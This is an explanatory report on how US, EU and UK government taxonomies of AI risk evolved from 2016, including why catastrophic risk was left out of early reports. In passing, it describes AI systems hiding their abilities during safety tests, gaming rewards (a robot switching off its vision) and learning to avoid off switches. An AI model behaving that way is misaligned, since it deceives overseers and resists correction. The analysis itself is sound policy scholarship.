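# How government taxonomies of AI risk have changed since 2016

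## What a government risk taxonomy is and how to read one

A risk taxonomy is a list that sorts possible harms into named categories. Since 2016, official bodies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have published many such lists for artificial intelligence (AI), though few of the drafters used the word taxonomy. Some appear in reports that only advise ministers, others in laws that carry fines. The early lists dealt mostly with bias, privacy, product safety, jobs, liability and weapons. Later ones added large-scale cyberattacks, the loss of human control over AI systems, and the use of AI to help make biological weapons.

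Governments use risk taxonomies to divide up work. A harm with its own category tends to get an office, a research budget or a legal duty, while other harms get attention less reliably. A decade of taxonomies is therefore a fair record of which harms governments were prepared to deal with. They are easy to misread, because drafters sort harms in different ways and use the same words for different things, and because the documents vary widely in authority.

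### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses their definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm. Harm is the damage itself, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. *Name it to tame it*, an article from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, illustrates the difference with a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. The hazard, which is the chemicals in the tanks, may be the same wherever the plant is.

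The European Commission's *Article 3* gives nearly the same definition of risk for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The definition doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. If an official multiplies them, a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths comes to 100 expected deaths, the same as an accident certain to kill 100 people. Another official might rank the unlikely disaster higher because a society may not recover from it. A third might leave it out because nobody can measure the one-in-10,000 probability. Much of the dispute over AI's largest risks is about this choice.

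Definitions also vary between documents. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by independent experts, defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. The OECD's experts call an event an "AI hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm and an "AI incident" once it has done so. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for British policymakers, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) write that communities "face" risks and "experience" harms, and that one community's risk may already be another's harm. For example, biased hiring software is a risk to future applicants and has already harmed those it unfairly rejected.

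### Three ways of sorting

Some taxonomies sort risks by the value harmed, such as privacy. Software that exposes medical records belongs under privacy whether a hospital, an insurer or an employer runs it. The AI Act takes this approach in its first article, which, in the copy held by the legal archive AGORA, names health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The Act also defines a "serious incident" by four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

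Other drafters sort risks by how a system is used, and hiring is the standard example. The part of the AI Act that companies deal with most does this too. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* explains that the law places uses in four tiers, from prohibited to largely unregulated. The "high-risk" tier carries strict duties. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists areas that can bring a system into that tier, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Sorting by use suits governments because most uses already have a regulator. For example, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) used self-driving cars as a case study, and the Department of Transportation was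 already adapting its rules for them.

The newest method is to sort risks by capability, meaning what a model can do, whoever uses it. The standard example is helping to make a weapon. Drafters turned to this method once developers began to sell general-purpose AI models, which can't be described by a single use because they can do many tasks and go into many products. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, compared the safety frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They found broad agreement on three capabilities: developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, conducting cyberattacks, and acting autonomously. They also warned that a list of capabilities leaves out slow and diffuse damage, such as the decay of democratic norms or large-scale discrimination.

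The same harm can be prominent under one method and invisible under another:

| Case | By value harmed | By use | By capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment software marks down women | Equality | Employment | No obvious place |
| A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | Safety | Driving | No obvious place |
| A chatbot helps a user to grow a pathogen | Safety | No obvious place | CBRN weapons |
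| A model hides its abilities during a safety test | Unclear until harm follows | No obvious place | Deception, evading oversight |

The gaps in the table affect any comparison over time. If officials sort risks by use in one year and by capability five years later, pathogens will appear on the later list and hiring may disappear from it, even if nobody's concerns have changed. In practice, drafters mix these methods, and some use others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks by whether the harm comes from malicious use, malfunction, or the wide adoption of AI across society.

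### From one person to everyone

Risks differ in size as well as kind. The smallest are harms to identifiable individuals, such as a refused loan or a wrongful arrest. A societal-scale risk threatens a whole society or its institutions, even if nobody dies. For example, if voters can no longer tell real recordings from fakes, the damage is societal even though no single voter could sue over it. A catastrophic risk is the possibility of mass death or very large damage, which some legislatures have defined with numerical thresholds. An existential risk is the possibility that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future.

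A single category can include harms of several of these sizes. "Safety" can cover both a faulty braking system and human extinction, so it is hard to tell what the word means on a list without the drafters' examples. Loss of control is similarly ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". This description doesn't specify how much damage results, so writers who list loss of control may mean anything from a runaway trading program to extinction.

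The term "systemic risk" causes the most confusion. In the EU's AI Act, it means large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The 2026 international report uses it for the effects of widespread adoption, mainly on jobs and people's autonomy, and notes in a footnote that the AI Act uses the term differently.

### Who writes the lists, and with what authority

In Washington, the committee report has the least force of these documents and binds nobody. The National Science and Technology Council coordinates science policy across federal agencies, and its 2016 report came from a subcommittee that included some twenty departments and agencies as well as White House offices. A national strategy, which usually comes from the White House, tells agencies and researchers what an administration means to pursue, but the next administration can ignore it. Agencies also issue guidance.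 The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) explains that an agency can publish or withdraw guidance quickly, without the public comment period that a formal rule normally requires, but that guidance generally does not bind companies.

An executive order has more authority, because the president signs it and it has the force of law where it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress gives the president. According to Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, an official usually writes a first draft, the White House budget office sends it to the interested agencies, and settling the wording commonly takes at least three drafts and three rounds of comments. The president is seldom involved at that stage. A later president can revoke an order at once but, as FAS's *What Can President Trump "Undo"?* points out, cannot repeal a statute alone, so a category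 that Congress writes into law can outlast the administration that wanted it. State legislatures also pass statutes, including some of the American laws on catastrophic AI risk.

The EU works differently because its elected parliament cannot, with few exceptions, propose laws. Article 225 of the EU's treaty (*Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*) lets a majority of all members ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, for a proposal. The Commission can refuse but must give reasons. Members can also pass resolutions that don't request a law. Either kind of resolution shows what a majority would support, but the EU may not act on it. The Commission writes most of the other documents. It publishes white papers to start a debate, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and communications to set out its own thinking. Communications have no legal effect, according to *EU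 decoded*, a glossary from ZEI, a research centre in Bonn. Regulations have the most legal force and bind the whole EU. Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopted the AI Act as a regulation.

In the UK Parliament, select committees of MPs or peers take evidence and publish reports. Ministers customarily reply, but they are free to disagree. Government departments write strategies and white papers. A British white paper is a policy document with proposals for future legislation, according to the terminology database Gaois. Only Acts of Parliament, and rules that ministers make under them, bind companies.

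Some influential lists come from outside government. States that attended Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit initiated the *International AI Safety Report*, but more than 100 independent experts wrote the 2026 edition and had full discretion over its content. Their list is good evidence of what specialists thought worth telling governments, but it does not show that any government agreed.

A new category therefore means more in a statute than in a committee report. A committee can easily add a paragraph to its report, but legislators who want to add a category to a statute must find a definition that a court can apply and win a majority despite objections from the companies that must comply. A harm may also be missing from a statute because nobody could define it well enough, even though the same government's advisers discuss it at length.

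### What AI could do in 2016

When the first of these lists appeared, each AI system was good at a single task. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the best system's error rate on a well-known photo-recognition test fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Companies were testing self-driving cars on public roads, generally with a person ready to take the wheel. The council saw a "broad chasm" between such narrow systems and general AI (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. But newspaper readers were already familiar with the idea of superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a bestselling book on it,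 and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned in public that AI might threaten humanity. When Stone, Brooks and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a broad survey from a Stanford-hosted panel, in September 2016, the news site Digital Trends headlined its story *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*.

### How a category can be missing

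Gaps are normal in these lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 43 classifications of AI risk, most of them by researchers, and checked each against a combined scheme of 23 subdomains. The average classification covered seven subdomains, and the fullest covered 16. A missing category is therefore weak evidence of anything unless the reader knows why it is missing.

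A risk is sometimes missing from a taxonomy because nobody thought of it. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, so no drafter in 2016 could have used it, though a few may have foreseen forged video. This is unlikely to explain why a 2016 taxonomy leaves out loss of control, because Janjeva and colleagues trace AI researchers' worry about it back to at least 1972, and newspapers were covering it by 2016.

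Sometimes the drafters considered a risk and rejected it. In the clearest early case, the National Science and Technology Council's report described machines that improve themselves beyond human control, with humanity "extinct at worst", and then advised that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Drafters who reject a risk may still accept that it is real but judge it too distant, too speculative, or another department's job.

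Sometimes a taxonomy also covers a risk under another name. The 2016 report has no category for dangerous cyber capabilities, but its passage on cybersecurity predicts that AI will play a growing part in attack as well as defence. A search for "dangerous cyber capabilities" will miss that passage. Matching terms can mislead a reader just as easily. Slattery and colleagues found that authors use even common terms such as "privacy" inconsistently, so two lists may use the same word for different risks.

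Telling these cases apart usually takes more than the published text. The text shows what the drafters agreed to print, when, and in whose name. It also includes any reasons they chose to give, which are worth assessing as arguments but may not be the reasons that decided the matter. Earlier drafts are more helpful because they show whether a category was removed before the final version, though the deletion alone does not show why. Public submissions show what material officials had available, but not who read it. The White House science office, for example, received and published 161 responses to its 2016 request for comments on AI.

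Authors occasionally explain why they changed a taxonomy. Raman and colleagues wrote that their November 2024 draft had defined intolerable misuse by capability alone, and that policy developments and a workshop with outside experts persuaded them to add discrimination and economic disruption. They were five named researchers writing their own paper, whereas an executive order that has been through three rounds of agency comments may have no single reason behind a given line. One official can strike out a phrase as unproven while another agrees to the cut only because the subject is outside the agency's remit.

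## What the first official reports listed, 2016 to early 2017

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union produced their first broad lists of AI's risks within about four months. On 12 October 2016, the White House released a National Science and Technology Council report, and a committee of British MPs published its own the same day. The European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots in February 2017. All three bodies worried about unsafe machines, biased or unexplained decisions, and lost jobs. They differed on what else to include, partly because they were answering different questions.

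### What each body set out to do

The council looked at federal policy as a whole. The White House science office held five public workshops on law, social good, the future of AI, safety and control, and economic effects. The report covers roughly the same topics and ends with 23 recommendations, mostly for federal agencies.

Two companion documents expanded on parts of the main report. NITRD, which coordinates the government's computing research, released *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* on the same day as the main report. The plan sets goals for federally funded research, so it lists harms only indirectly. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2016), the last of the plan's seven strategies was to find out how many AI researchers the country would need. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and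 the Economy* (2016) came out in December and dealt with jobs and wages.

MPs on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. They received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses. *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the resulting report, summed up the ethical issues as verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety.

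The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) had the narrowest purpose. Members used Article 225 to ask the Commission for a law on civil liability, the rules on who must pay compensation for damage. They wanted it to cover legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years and limited their general principles to non-military uses. Even so, they listed more kinds of harm than the other two bodies, perhaps because six other parliamentary committees, on subjects from transport to public health, had contributed opinions.

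### Accidents and who pays for them

The council used cars and drones as its main examples of safety risks. It told agencies to start with their existing rules and ask whether those needed changing. Most people who answered its request for comments also thought broad regulation of AI was unwise at that stage.

It is hard to test whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers because serious accidents are rare. American traffic killed about one person for every 100 million miles driven, or a hundredth of a death per million miles, so a test fleet that drives a million miles without a death provides almost no evidence about whether it is safer. The council added that a system trained on examples copes best with situations like those in its training data, which has few examples of dangerous situations. Airlines shared data on near misses, but carmakers had no comparable system. The Federal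 Aviation Administration had just introduced a rule that limited small commercial drones to daylight flights below 400 feet and within the operator's sight, and banned flights over people.

The British and European reports covered liability at length, but the council's report had no section on it. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, gave the Commons committee the example of a driverless car that causes one harm to avoid another. The manufacturer, the software developer or the owner might be responsible. It warned that if Parliament left the question to the courts, judges could settle it only after someone had been harmed. The government's answer was to extend compulsory motor insurance to cover periods when the car is driving itself, and to let insurers recover the money under existing law.

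The European Parliament saw a problem with a 1985 directive that makes producers liable for defective products. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If a care robot leaves the factory in good order, learns from its own experience in a patient's home and then injures the patient, there may be no defect to prove. Members asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. They accepted that, for the time being, a human had to be held responsible.

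### Decisions about people

All three bodies listed bias. The council's best-known example was risk-scoring software that some American judges used in bail and sentencing decisions. Journalists at ProPublica had found evidence that the software's scores were racially biased.

The researcher Moritz Hardt gave a more instructive example. A company trains a model to spot false names. Invented names are often unique, so the model learns to treat unique names as likely to be false. A small ethnic minority with its own naming customs will have more names that occur only once in the data, so the model will wrongly reject more of its members. This can happen even if nobody involved is prejudiced and the data represent the population accurately. Dave Coplin of Microsoft instead told the Commons committee that every algorithm contains the biases of the people who wrote it. Both explanations can be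 true, but while more careful programmers would help with the problem Coplin described, Hardt's would remain until someone tested the model on minority names.

The committee used AlphaGo to illustrate the problem of transparency. In one game against Lee Sedol, the program played a move so odd that commentators assumed it had malfunctioned, but it went on to win. Nobody could fully explain the move. That does no harm in a board game, but a patient may want to know why a program recommends a treatment. The European Parliament demanded the most transparency. It wanted people to be able to get the reasons for any AI-assisted decision that substantially affects their lives, in a form humans can understand. Experts at the American workshops had warned that advanced systems are inherently hard to explain, so engineers did not yet know how to meet this demand.

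Privacy had its own section in the British report because of press stories about Google DeepMind's access to NHS patient records. Journalists had asked how much data the company could see and whether patients had consented. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute told the committee that AI can reduce privacy even if people share no more data, because it can extract more information from the same records. The European Parliament was more concerned that robots in homes and other private places can collect personal data and send it elsewhere. The American council mentioned privacy only in passing.

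### Jobs, wages and wealth

The Executive Office of the President cited estimates that automation threatened anywhere from 9 to 47 percent of American jobs over the next decade or two. For comparison, it noted that closing or shrinking businesses already eliminated about 6 percent of jobs every three months, while others created slightly more. This comparison is a little too reassuring, because a waiter whose restaurant closes can look for work at another, while someone whose whole occupation disappears has to retrain. The White House economists acknowledged this when they wrote that much would depend on how fast the losses came and how concentrated they were.

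In Britain, the Commons committee heard that 35 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation over 10 to 20 years. Angus Knowles-Cutler of the consultancy Deloitte pointed out that this figure reflected only what was technically possible and left out the cost of the machines and any public resistance. Deloitte estimated that jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times as vulnerable as jobs paying £100,000 or more. The MPs did not choose between the forecasts. They called for retraining and criticised ministers because a digital strategy due that January was late.

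Besides wages, the American and European reports covered the distribution of wealth and power. The Executive Office of the President described a possible future in which a few companies dominate their markets and the gains from AI go to a select few, but it considered higher wages and more leisure more likely. The European Parliament warned of a "high concentration of wealth and influence in the hands of a minority". It also asked the Commission to study whether national social security systems would remain viable.

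### Control, hacking and weapons

All three lists included human control, though the examples were small in scale. The council quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei and others that uses a cleaning robot as its running example. A robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess might switch off its own vision. Another might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean the room, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying new methods. The council described progress on these problems as slow and recommended developing AI safety into a proper engineering field.

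The Commons committee cited the same paper and reported that DeepMind and Oxford academics were working on a "kill switch" that a system would not learn to avoid. The MPs' main concern under this heading was verification, meaning proof that a system does what its makers intended. A tester can check ordinary software before release, but a system that keeps learning may behave differently a month later. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told the committee that "no clear paths exist" for checking such systems. The European Parliament said that humans must have control over intelligent machines at all times and, in its model licence, asked designers to build in kill switches.

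The official lists in 2016 already included the technical problem of a machine that learns to avoid its off switch, a standard example in arguments about loss of control. Their categories did not cover the possibility that the damage might be much greater than a minor accident, such as a broken vase.

Only the American report had a section on cybersecurity. The council described a Defense Department contest in August 2016 in which automated systems competed to find and repair software flaws before an attacker could use them. It also warned that AI systems themselves need protection from attack. The European Parliament's most vivid example was a hacker switching off or wiping a medical implant, which could kill the patient.

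The American and British governments took similar positions on autonomous weapons. Since 2012, the United States had required senior officials to review such weapons before development and again before use, but had not banned them. British ministers told a UN meeting in 2015 that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 disagreed and told the Commons committee that a human should always specify the target. The European Parliament left military uses aside. It mentioned weapons of mass destruction only when it asked that export controls on goods that could help spread them also cover robots.

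### Care and companionship

Only the European Parliament listed emotional attachment to robots as a risk, especially for children, elderly people and people with disabilities, who might come to depend on a machine. It also warned that care could become less humane if robots replaced nurses and carers, although it accepted that robots might give staff more time with patients. It linked both concerns to dignity. Its model licence for users is unusually detailed and includes, for example, an instruction to consider turning off video monitors during intimate procedures.

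The Parliament's proposed definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", so it would have excluded chatbots, even though the concern about attachment applies just as well to them.

### The three lists side by side

The table covers the three main documents, with page numbers for the American report and paragraph numbers for the other two. Recitals are the lettered clauses at the start of the European resolution that give its reasons.

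| Category | United States, October 2016 | United Kingdom, October 2016 | European Union, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and drone safety | Yes, pp. 18–22 | Cars only, mainly under liability, paras 52–55 | Yes, paras 24–30 |
| Liability | No section | Yes, paras 52–58 | Yes, recitals Z–AI, paras 49–59 |
| Bias | Yes, pp. 30–32 | Yes, paras 47–49 | Yes, recital H, para 10 |
| Transparency | Yes, p. 31 | Yes, paras 43–46 | Yes, para 12 |
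| Privacy | In passing, e.g. p. 35 | Yes, paras 50–51 | Yes, recital N, paras 14, 20–21 |
| Jobs and skills | Yes, pp. 26–29 | Yes, paras 12–37 | Yes, recitals I–J, paras 41–46 |
| Wage inequality | Yes, pp. 2, 29 | Yes, paras 21–22 | Only through recital K |
| Concentrated wealth | Only in the December report, p. 2 | No section | Yes, recital K |
| Testing and human control | Yes, pp. 32–34 | Yes, paras 39–42 | Yes, para 3 and annex |
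| Cybersecurity | Yes, p. 36 | No section | Yes, paras 21, 39 |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes, pp. 37–38 | Yes, paras 56–58 | No, civil uses only |
| Dignity in care | No section | No section | Yes, recital O, para 32 |
| Emotional attachment | No section | No section | Yes, para 3 |
| Environmental cost | No section | No section | Yes, para 47 |
| Machines beyond human ability | Described and set aside, p. 8 | Mentioned, para 6 | Mentioned, recital P |

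Officials in Washington and members of the European Parliament both listed widening inequality and concentrated wealth, which are risks to society as a whole. But none of the three bodies made catastrophic or existential risk its own category, with analysis and recommendations like those for cars or bias.

### Where the categories came from

Many of the categories were older than the reports. The council said its worries about justice, fairness and accountability were the same ones the White House had raised in its work on "big data", the large-scale collection and analysis of information. It cited reports from 2014 and May 2016, the second on civil rights. The Commons committee referred to its own recent report, *The big data dilemma*, on privacy, consent and discriminatory profiling. That report had already recommended a Council of Data Ethics, which the government was setting up. The MPs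 also repeated recommendations on skills from three earlier inquiries.

The discussion of liability drew on existing product law. The European Parliament based its argument on gaps in the 1985 product liability directive, and British ministers planned to rely on the Consumer Protection Act. Cars, aircraft and weapons also had regulators or review procedures before any AI reports covered them.

Drafters who start from existing reports and laws will find it easier to list harms that already have a name and a responsible office. This can't fully explain the lists, because officials could also add new categories when they wanted to. The council devoted most of a page to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when the paper was only four months old, and officials listed robot companionship although it had no obvious regulator.

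### What Cath and colleagues thought was missing

Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017) made an early comparison of the three lists in *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*. They examined each report's vision of society, the roles it set out for government, industry and researchers, and where its recommendations fell short. Overall, they judged that the reports dealt adequately with a range of ethical, social and economic topics. All three emphasised transparency, accountability and a positive effect on the economy and society.

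Their main criticism was that the reports lacked an overall political vision and a long-term strategy. They thought each government had listed problems without describing the society it wanted AI to help build, and that industry would fill the gap. They also thought the American report relied too much on companies to regulate themselves. It recommended no specific methods for making AI explainable, although they noted that the companion research plan went further. That plan called for systems that can explain their results, and acknowledged that the self-explaining methods then available were generally less accurate.

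Their comparison has two limitations. For the EU, Cath and colleagues used a committee draft from May 2016, which members changed before adopting it. Cath and colleagues criticised the draft for not making transparency a guiding principle, but the adopted resolution does. The draft also considered a new tax to make up for revenue lost to automation and a duty on companies to disclose what they saved in social security contributions, but the adopted resolution includes neither. The second limitation is that Cath and colleagues praised the British committee's proposal for a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, their own employer, though they disclosed the connection in a footnote.

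They did not name catastrophic or existential risk among the gaps. Their closest criticism was that the American report offered only conventional answers to AI-assisted cyber conflict, which they feared could escalate. This suggests that specialists in digital ethics could find the range of topics in all three lists adequate in early 2017. Other experts may have disagreed, since some had raised much larger dangers in their submissions to the same inquiries.

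### Reading the omissions

The drafters seldom explained why they left a topic out. The American research plan explicitly excludes AI's effect on jobs as outside its scope, in a passage that Cath and colleagues quote. The European list omits autonomous weapons because the European Parliament confined its principles to civil uses. But the American council gave no reason for having no section on liability. Its members may have thought the subject was outside their remit, since state law governs most compensation for accidents in the United States, or they may equally have run out of time.

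The texts vary just as much in how they treat machines that surpass human ability. Only the council gave reasons for setting the danger aside. The Commons committee quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and others in its introduction and then moved on. The European resolution has one sentence on the possibility, left after members deleted the rest of a longer clause.

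## Why catastrophic risk was left out: drafts, amendments and submissions

Before they finished their texts, the drafters in Washington, Brussels and London had all encountered the argument that AI might escape human control. The Americans described the danger and gave reasons for setting it aside. A committee of the European Parliament included it in a draft, then cut it. British MPs questioned witnesses about it in public but wrote almost nothing about it in their final text. Drafts, amendments and submissions reveal more about these decisions than the finished texts do, although few of the people involved wrote down their reasons.

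### The American passage on superintelligence

The National Science and Technology Council discussed superintelligence in the introduction to its report, as part of an account of the current state of AI, rather than in the later section on safety and control. Researchers had tried for decades to reach general AI by extending narrow systems and had made little progress. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

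The council then described how the danger might arise. An AI system that can design better AI systems could produce a successor more intelligent than itself, which could do the same, until machines were far more intelligent than people. This is known as an "intelligence explosion". If such machines also controlled many critical systems, humans might at best lose control of their destiny and at worst go extinct. The council remarked that science fiction writers had long used this scenario and that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. It also described a more positive view, which it said many researchers held, of AI systems as helpers and teammates that work safely.

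Finally, the council argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near-to-medium term whether the fears are right or wrong. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities. For example, engineers need a reliable way to interrupt a warehouse robot today, and research on this might also help with a far more capable machine later. If every sensible measure is worth taking either way, a government loses nothing by leaving the question of superintelligence open.

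This argument concerns what officials should do next, so it could hold even if extinction were probable in the long run. The council accepted that it was prudent to pay some attention to harmful superintelligence, but did not want such concerns to be "the main driver of public policy".

### The survey and the president's interview

Later in the same report, the council cited a survey of AI researchers. Eighty percent believed people would eventually build human-level general AI, and half thought it at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Most also expected general AI to then surpass humans.

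These figures are hard to reconcile with the report's cover letter, in which John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before October 2036. Someone who sees a 50% chance of it by 2040 can agree only by placing almost all of that probability between late 2036 and 2040. Holdren and Smith may have agreed with the more sceptical half of the respondents. The council reasonably described the survey's predictions as highly uncertain, but its own forecast was the same kind of prediction.

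The council did want officials to watch for signs of progress. It had asked researchers what would show that general AI was approaching. Some looked for a single system that could do a wider range of tasks, such as a robot as capable as a person at all routine housework. Others looked for a single method that succeeded where engineers had needed several. A third group named specific technical problems, most often transfer learning, which means applying what a system has learned in one task to new ones.

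President Obama took a similar position in a *Wired* interview, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes. He thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he saw "some prudence" in choosing benchmarks that would show when general AI was getting close. If it was three or five decades away, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do. Obama and the council both relied on advance warning. Their approach fails if the signs are ambiguous or come too late for governments to prepare.

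### The submissions to the White House

Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 public responses on 6 September, five weeks before the report came out. Ed Felten co-chaired the subcommittee that developed the report, and Terah Lyons was its executive secretary, so the people in charge of drafting had the submissions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, then published excerpts from responses about safety and the long term. The excerpts show the arguments available to officials, but not how many of the 161 respondents held each view.

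Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford, proposed four topics for research:

- **Scalable oversight:** keeping a system's behaviour as intended when people can check its work only rarely.
- **Interruptibility:** removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped.
- **Reward hacking:** preventing a system from satisfying the letter of its goal in a destructive way.
- **Value learning:** working out what people want from their behaviour, even when they behave irrationally.

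Nate Soares of MIRI worried that a system might be very good at pursuing programmed goals that did not match what people intended. He tried to separate this concern from the Hollywood version, in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, gave the example of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Aguirre thought people would always leave something out of a formal statement of their values, because they take so much for granted.

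Some companies were also concerned. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public funding for research on aligning AI with users' values before serious problems occurred. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

On the other side, Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. He thought successes such as AlphaGo had misled the public into believing that AI had general intelligence. Sven Koenig, writing for a second society of computer scientists, said superintelligence was decades away and might never be achievable. *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2016), from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, dismissed talk of an existential threat as unfounded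 and alarmist.

Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. This is a poor objection to Soares, whose argument doesn't depend on sentience. Hagemann (2016), writing for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made a better objection in *Public Interest Comment*: nobody had quantified the risk of a runaway AI, so officials should not speak as if it were known. He added that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

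The two sides disagreed more about the danger than about policy. Soares recommended against broad regulation and asked for research and incentives for developers to cooperate rather than race each other. The AAAI, though sceptical, called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It also asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, reviewed the comments and found that the most restrictive proposals stemmed instead from worries about discrimination and structural inequality.

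MIRI called the council's report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. The council had also departed from some of the sceptics' advice. The Niskanen Center later repeated that it had advised against discussing doomsday scenarios at all, whereas the council had described one that ended in extinction.

That also counts against a suspicion raised by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. The council had noted that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) guessed that White House staff knew the comparison was an understatement and chose it to avoid alarming the public. Officials trying to avoid alarm would probably also have left out extinction.

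### The European Parliament's deleted clause

Mady Delvaux, the rapporteur (the member who drafts a committee's report), wrote in a recital of the European Parliament's May 2016 draft that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". She added that if humanity did not prepare, this could threaten its capacity to control its own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species".

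The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), dated 26 October, sets 132 proposed changes beside the original wording. Five of them concern this recital:

| Version | When AI might surpass people | Danger to control and survival |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, May 2016 | Within a few decades | Included |
| Amendment 60 (Schaake, Kallas, van Miltenburg) | Whole recital deleted | Deleted |
| Amendment 61 (Voss) | Within a few decades | Deleted |
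| Amendment 62 (Dzhambazki) | Within a few decades | Kept, as a danger "at some future point" |
| Amendment 63 (Marias) | Within a few decades, "to some degree" | Kept |
| Amendment 64 (Delvaux) | In the long term | Kept |
| Committee report, January 2017 | In the long term | Deleted |
| Adopted resolution, February 2017 | In the long term | Deleted |

The committee's version combines Axel Voss's cut with Delvaux's later date, leaving only the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The committee therefore made the cut between late October and 27 January, the date of the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The full Parliament did not change the sentence. Three of the five amendments would have kept the mention of the danger.

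None of the five amendments comes with a written reason, but the same members' other amendments suggest possible motives. Marietje Schaake and Kaja Kallas, with Matthijs van Miltenburg, also tried to delete the opening recital about Frankenstein's monster and other artificial beings. They wanted to replace a line about humankind standing "on the threshold" of a new era with one about production costs and fundamental rights. They also proposed a new recital on discrimination and due process in machine learning, which the committee accepted. They apparently wanted a more sober text about present problems. Voss proposed replacing a long recital on robots and human dignity with a single short principle, so he may only have wanted a more concise document.

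The committee also dropped a prediction of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term. Delvaux herself was one of the members who proposed the cut. Her colleagues may have disliked sweeping claims about the distant future, whether hopeful or frightening.

Another deletion shows that cutting a passage is weak evidence of what members thought about the risk it described. The committee's report of January 2017 still had a recital on job losses, the strain on pensions and social security, and a possible tax on work done by robots. The tax wording came from an amendment by the Greek member Eleftherios Synadinos. The adopted text omits the whole recital. Members can hardly have thought job losses too fanciful to mention, because they kept another recital on jobs vulnerable to automation. They may have objected to the tax and dropped the rest along with it.

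In its adopted resolution, the European Parliament still asked the Commission and national governments to encourage studies of the possible long-term effects of robotics and AI, including the dangers.

### What British MPs heard and what they printed

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held the first hearing of its inquiry on 24 May 2016. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, began by quoting Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" (*Oral evidence*, 2016). Graham Stringer later apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question", whether AI might get out of control as it does in the film.

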